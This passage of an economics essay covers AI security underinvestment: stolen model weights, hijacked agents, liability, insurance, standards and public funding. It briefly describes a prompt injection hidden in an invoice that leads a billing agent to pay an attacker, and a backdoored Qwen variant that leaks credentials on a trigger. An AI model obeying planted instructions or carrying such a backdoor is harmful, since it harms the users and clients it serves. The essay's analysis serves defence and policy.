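| Developer's total cost | $75 million | $100 million |
| Other people's expected loss | $150 million | $75 million |
| Total for everyone | $225 million | $175 million |

The larger budget makes society as a whole $50 million better off but the developer $25 million worse off. Economists call the harm to other people an externality because the developer, who decides how much to spend, doesn't bear it.

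The gap can be wider when protection comes in steps. In the example with ten routes to the weights, closing them all at $11 million each cost more than the developer expected to lose, so its best budget was zero. If the theft would do $4 billion of harm in total, the expected loss without protection is about $400 million. Closing all ten routes for $110 million is then clearly worthwhile overall, but the developer still has no reason to pay for it.

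### What falls on other people

The $3 billion is invented, and the real figure depends on what the thief does with the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could distribute the model widely without its safeguards, and that a rival country could wipe out years of technological advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves don't face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to release models safely. A hospital attacked with a stolen model would bear its own losses and might never learn which model the attackers had used.

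Sabotage can leave the developer with almost no loss. IFP gives the example of a backdoor that a foreign adversary plants in a model to use in wartime. The backdoor wouldn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime.

Since open models can substitute for many stolen ones, the externality is probably largest for dangerous models that a developer withholds from the public.

When an attacker hijacks an agent, the losses may fall on the user whose money it sends, the customers whose records it can read, and anyone who trusts a message from the user's account. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on protecting it. Wider deployment earns more money, but it also makes a breach more likely and more damaging. The chance of a breach is

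deployment / (deployment + security spending)

In one of Choi's examples, a financial company's breaches cost outsiders as much as they cost the company. The company would choose a deployment level of 1.84, compared with 4 if there were no risk. By Choi's formulas, the best level for society is about 0.53 if a regulator can control both deployment and security spending. If the regulator can control only deployment, the best level is 0.26, because the company still spends too little on security.

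Choi presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates of real deployment. But they show that a company can harm outsiders by giving its agents too much access, as well as by securing those agents poorly. Choi recommends limiting what a compromised agent can reach, which reduces the loss for everyone.

### When security depends on several developers

If several developers have similar models, a thief can steal from whichever has the worst security, so one careful developer can do little to stop the thief from getting a model that capable.

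Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses the defence of a city to describe three ways in which security can depend on several people. If a wall's strength depends on all the work people put into it, security depends on their total effort. If attackers can climb over the wall's lowest point, security depends on the weakest effort. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, security depends on the best effort.

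Suppose developers A and B have equally good models. If either model were stolen, A would lose $1 billion in sales and B would lose $400 million. Each can buy protection on the same terms as in the $25 million example. The table shows what each would spend if it considered only its own costs.

| What security depends on | A spends | B spends | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest effort | $6.6 million | $6.6 million | 7.9% |
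| Total effort | $25 million | Nothing | 5% |
| Best effort | $25 million | Nothing | 5% |

In the first row, B stops at $6.6 million because more protection isn't worth the cost to B. A would like more, but anything it spends beyond B's level is wasted because the thief will go to B. In the other rows, B leaves the work to A, which is called free riding.

The weights of similar models fit the weakest-effort case. Open-source software that many developers use is closer to the total-effort case, since each company's testing helps the others. A published design for a secure data centre fits the best-effort case, because one good design is enough for everyone.

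Together, A and B would be better off if each spent about $16.8 million, which would cut the chance of theft to 6 per cent. A would gain about $9 million and B would lose about $2.5 million, so A could profitably pay B to improve its security.

Varian finds that when a system's reliability depends on whoever makes the least effort, adding more people makes it less reliable if their costs differ. As more companies build leading models, at least one is more likely to have poor security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

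The example assumes that A loses the same amount whoever the thief robs. A real developer would probably lose more if the thief took its own weights, so it has a reason to be better protected than its rivals. But if better protection only sends the thief to an equally good model elsewhere, it doesn't help the people the thief later harms.

### Does competition help?

IFP argues that competition weakens security, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. The opposing argument is that competition should improve security, because customers avoid insecure companies.

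Customers can reward good security only if they can recognise it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models firms whose clients can't see how much the firms spend on security. The firms can try to signal that they are secure, but they still invest too little.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives some support to the more hopeful view. In this model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. The game has four stages:

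1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for example by giving the model more safety training.
2. Each firm negotiates a fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much to add to the provider's safety work.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Accidents cost the firms money through fines or damage to their reputations. These costs fall as firms invest more in safety, following the same division formula as in the Gordon-Loeb model. A safer firm has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's combined profit. For five firms with fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas give a safety level 91 per cent higher than the one that maximises combined profit.

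The provider may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. Suppose it charges a subscription and has half the bargaining power, and the usefulness of its safety data grows only with the square root of the amount. If its customers also invest, the provider collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

In this model, more competition doesn't always make AI safer, because adding firms leaves each with less profit to protect and lowers the safety level it aims for.

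Tsoy's model has no attacker and excludes catastrophic risks. It is therefore most relevant to agents whose failures customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice. If a developer's weights are stolen, its customers may notice nothing, because the service works as before. The claim that competition lowers security is more convincing for weights, especially because the strongest protections slow research, but IFP does not measure the effect.

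### Following a loss from a hijacked agent

Suppose an accounting firm uses an agent to pay its clients' bills. An attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, a document reader from another supplier passes the instruction to the model, and the agent sends $40,000 of a client's money to the attacker.

The client would probably ask the accounting firm for the money. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. That case involved a mistake, not an attack, but it suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming its AI.

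The firm might then try to recover the $40,000 from its suppliers. Suppose their contracts limit damages to one year's fees, which are $1,200 for the document reader and $6,000 for the model. Even if both suppliers paid the maximum, the firm would still lose $32,800.

Such a limit also weakens the model developer's reason to fix the problem. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of this loss in a year, they expect to lose $400,000 between them. A $100,000 repair would be well worth making, but the developer expects to pay only $60,000 in damages, so it would need another reason to make the repair, such as keeping its customers.

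Companies that can negotiate may avoid this problem. In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from the firms to the provider doesn't change anyone's profit or the level of safety. The provider charges higher fees instead. This result assumes the two sides bargain over safety as well as price, which a small accounting firm probably can't do with a large AI developer.

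A company that runs an open-weight model takes on even more of the risk. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that such a company may have to supply the safeguards and monitoring that a closed model's provider would normally handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature to confirm that nobody has altered it since its release, and to use defences they can update quickly, such as filters and access limits.

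Testing a model's behaviour isn't enough to rule out a backdoor. Researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide one in a version of Alibaba's Qwen. When they ran the model as a coding agent, it handed over a project's credentials once a trigger appeared. A company that downloaded such a model might have nobody to sue, and would itself have to find and remove the backdoor.

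### Liability

Making a developer pay for the harm to others would bring its security budget closer to the best one for society. If it had to pay the full $3 billion in damages on top of its own $1 billion loss, it would spend $75 million on security. The table shows how this liability can fail to work.

| Developer's liability | Loss it takes into account | Best budget | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
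| None | $1 billion | $25 million | 5% |
| Full | $4 billion | $75 million | 2.5% |
| Full, but the developer goes bankrupt after losing $2 billion | $2 billion | $46 million | 3.5% |
| Full, but victims can prove only a tenth of the harm | $1.3 billion | $32 million | 4.4% |

Victims of attacks that use stolen weights would have serious difficulty proving their case. They would have to show that the attacker used a stolen model, identify the developer it came from, and show that an open model wouldn't have worked just as well. Losses involving agents should be easier to prove, because they are usually smaller and the company may have a record of what the agent did.

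The liability rule that courts use also affects how careful each party is. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Varian shows that this doesn't generally work when security depends on whoever makes the least effort, because anyone who expects full compensation has no reason to be careful. If a model developer had to cover every loss from a hijacked agent, the company using the agent might give it access to everything.

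Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Suppose the court requires $75 million of security spending. A developer that meets this standard has an expected total cost of $100 million, including $25 million for its own expected loss. A developer that spends only $25 million on security and has to pay for all the harm has an expected total cost of $225 million, so meeting the standard is cheaper.

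Negligence doesn't solve the problem of proof, however. If victims can prove only a tenth of the harm, the developer can spend $32 million and risk having to pay damages, for a total cost of $89 million, which is cheaper than meeting the standard. The court also has to know how much care to require, which is difficult when nobody has measured the breach function.

Liability might even deter some thieves by raising the developer's potential loss. Varian models a contest whose outcome depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. The attacker gives up if the defender has more at stake relative to the cost of its effort. If effort costs both sides the same, a thief who values the weights at $2 billion will keep attacking a developer that would lose $1 billion, but not one that would lose $4 billion. This assumes that the developer can keep adding effort until the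 thief gives up, which some developers can't do against a state.

### Insurance

Insurance spreads losses that might bankrupt one company, and an insurer can encourage better security by charging careful customers less. But a badly designed policy makes security worse. If an insurer covered the developer's whole $1 billion loss for a fixed premium, the developer's best extra security budget would fall from $25 million to zero.

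If the insurer could measure security and set the premium equal to the expected loss, the developer would again spend $25 million. It would have no reason to spend $75 million, because the policy wouldn't cover the $3 billion of harm to others unless the developer was liable for it. So insurance can't correct the externality by itself.

Insurers are now adding exclusions for some AI risks when customers renew their policies. Older policies often covered these risks without mentioning AI, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* explains. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, published forms that exclude harm from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that many leading insurers have filed to adopt them. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute"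 exclusion for claims arising from anyone's use of AI.

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, writes that these exclusions are spreading through policies that cover general liability and professional mistakes. An exclusion makes a company bear its own losses, which could lead it to improve its security, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Lucas writes that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover.

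Policy wording also leaves room for dispute. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard, where policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

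Insurers have good reason to worry about agents, because many agents rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will nearly always pay between $7 million and $13 million. But if they all come from one flaw in a shared model, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. According to aicentral, an executive at the insurance company Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he was worried about a failure that hit thousands of customers at once.

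Some insurers are still willing to cover agents. Cowbell plans to start offering a policy on 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use them. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says the policy could cover payments sent to the wrong place, exposed data and agents that exceed their authority. The policy may also produce some of the first good data on how often these losses occur. Stolen weights are much harder to insure because there are few known cases and one loss could be enormous.

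### Mandatory standards and audits

A government can also require a minimum level of security. This suits model weights because the requirement applies before any theft, doesn't depend on proving harm afterwards, and can raise the security of the weakest developer. But it has to cover every developer with a similar model. If one country sets a high standard and another sets none, a thief can steal a similar model from a developer in the second country.

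The penalty for ignoring the standard also has to be large enough to deter developers from doing so. In the $75 million example, a developer that secretly spends only $25 million saves $25 million overall. If an audit has a 50 per cent chance of catching it, the fine has to be above $50 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It requires large developers to publish their plans for protecting unreleased weights and to follow them, but it doesn't set a minimum security level. A company can therefore make compliance easier by promising less. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

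The EU's code of practice asks developers to state which attackers they aim to stop, including criminals and insiders. This is closer to a real standard, although signing the code is voluntary.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* finds that a minimum standard can correct the low spending that results when clients can't see a firm's security, as can shifting losses from clients to firms. Tsoy also finds that a minimum standard never reduces safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market, though a very strict one could drive out the provider or stop firms from using AI. An earlier model by Laufer and others found that weak regulation could backfire, so the result depends on how the model represents costs and competition. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which would be hard for audits to achieve.

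An auditor who only reads documents may approve a system that a capable intruder could enter. IFP proposes that government hackers attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and employees' credentials. These exercises would show much more about how well a system is protected against states than a checklist would, but they would also give the testers dangerous knowledge of how to steal the weights.

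Standards for agents go out of date faster. A rule that requires a particular filter might force companies to keep paying for it after attackers have learned to beat it. A better rule would require companies to test against adaptive attacks and fix serious flaws within a set time.

### Public funding

A subsidy makes security cheaper for the developer. In the example, three-quarters of the harm falls on others, so the government would have to pay three-quarters of each security dollar to make the developer spend $75 million. This would cost the government $56 million, but $19 million of that would go towards the first $25 million, which the developer would have spent anyway. Subsidizing only the spending above $25 million, at the same rate, would cost $37.5 million and have the same effect. But the government would have to know how much the developer had planned to spend, and the developer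 would have a reason to understate it.

Tsoy points out that a subsidy also has to reach the right company. If the firms that use a model already invest in safety, subsidising them raises total safety investment. If they leave safety to the provider, the subsidy should go to the provider instead.

Public money could be especially useful for fixed costs. In the earlier example of a $30 million secure building, the developer was better off spending nothing, which left a 10 per cent chance of theft. If the government paid for the building, the developer would spend $25 million on other protection and halve that chance. Other people's expected loss would fall by $150 million, five times what the government spent.

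IFP wants the American government to build SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It suggests starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. The government would own the full-scale facilities and operate them with private companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

Nobody has built such a facility, so there is no evidence that it would work as planned or that developers would use it. A developer might stay away to avoid delays or government control. Putting several companies' best models in one place would also create a very attractive target, and a single mistake could expose them all.

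Governments could help more cheaply by sharing what they know about attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack the classified intelligence that governments have. A warning that a particular state was trying to break in could save a developer from spending heavily on the wrong threat.

IFP also suggests using the pilot sites as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. This would protect only models that nobody had already copied.
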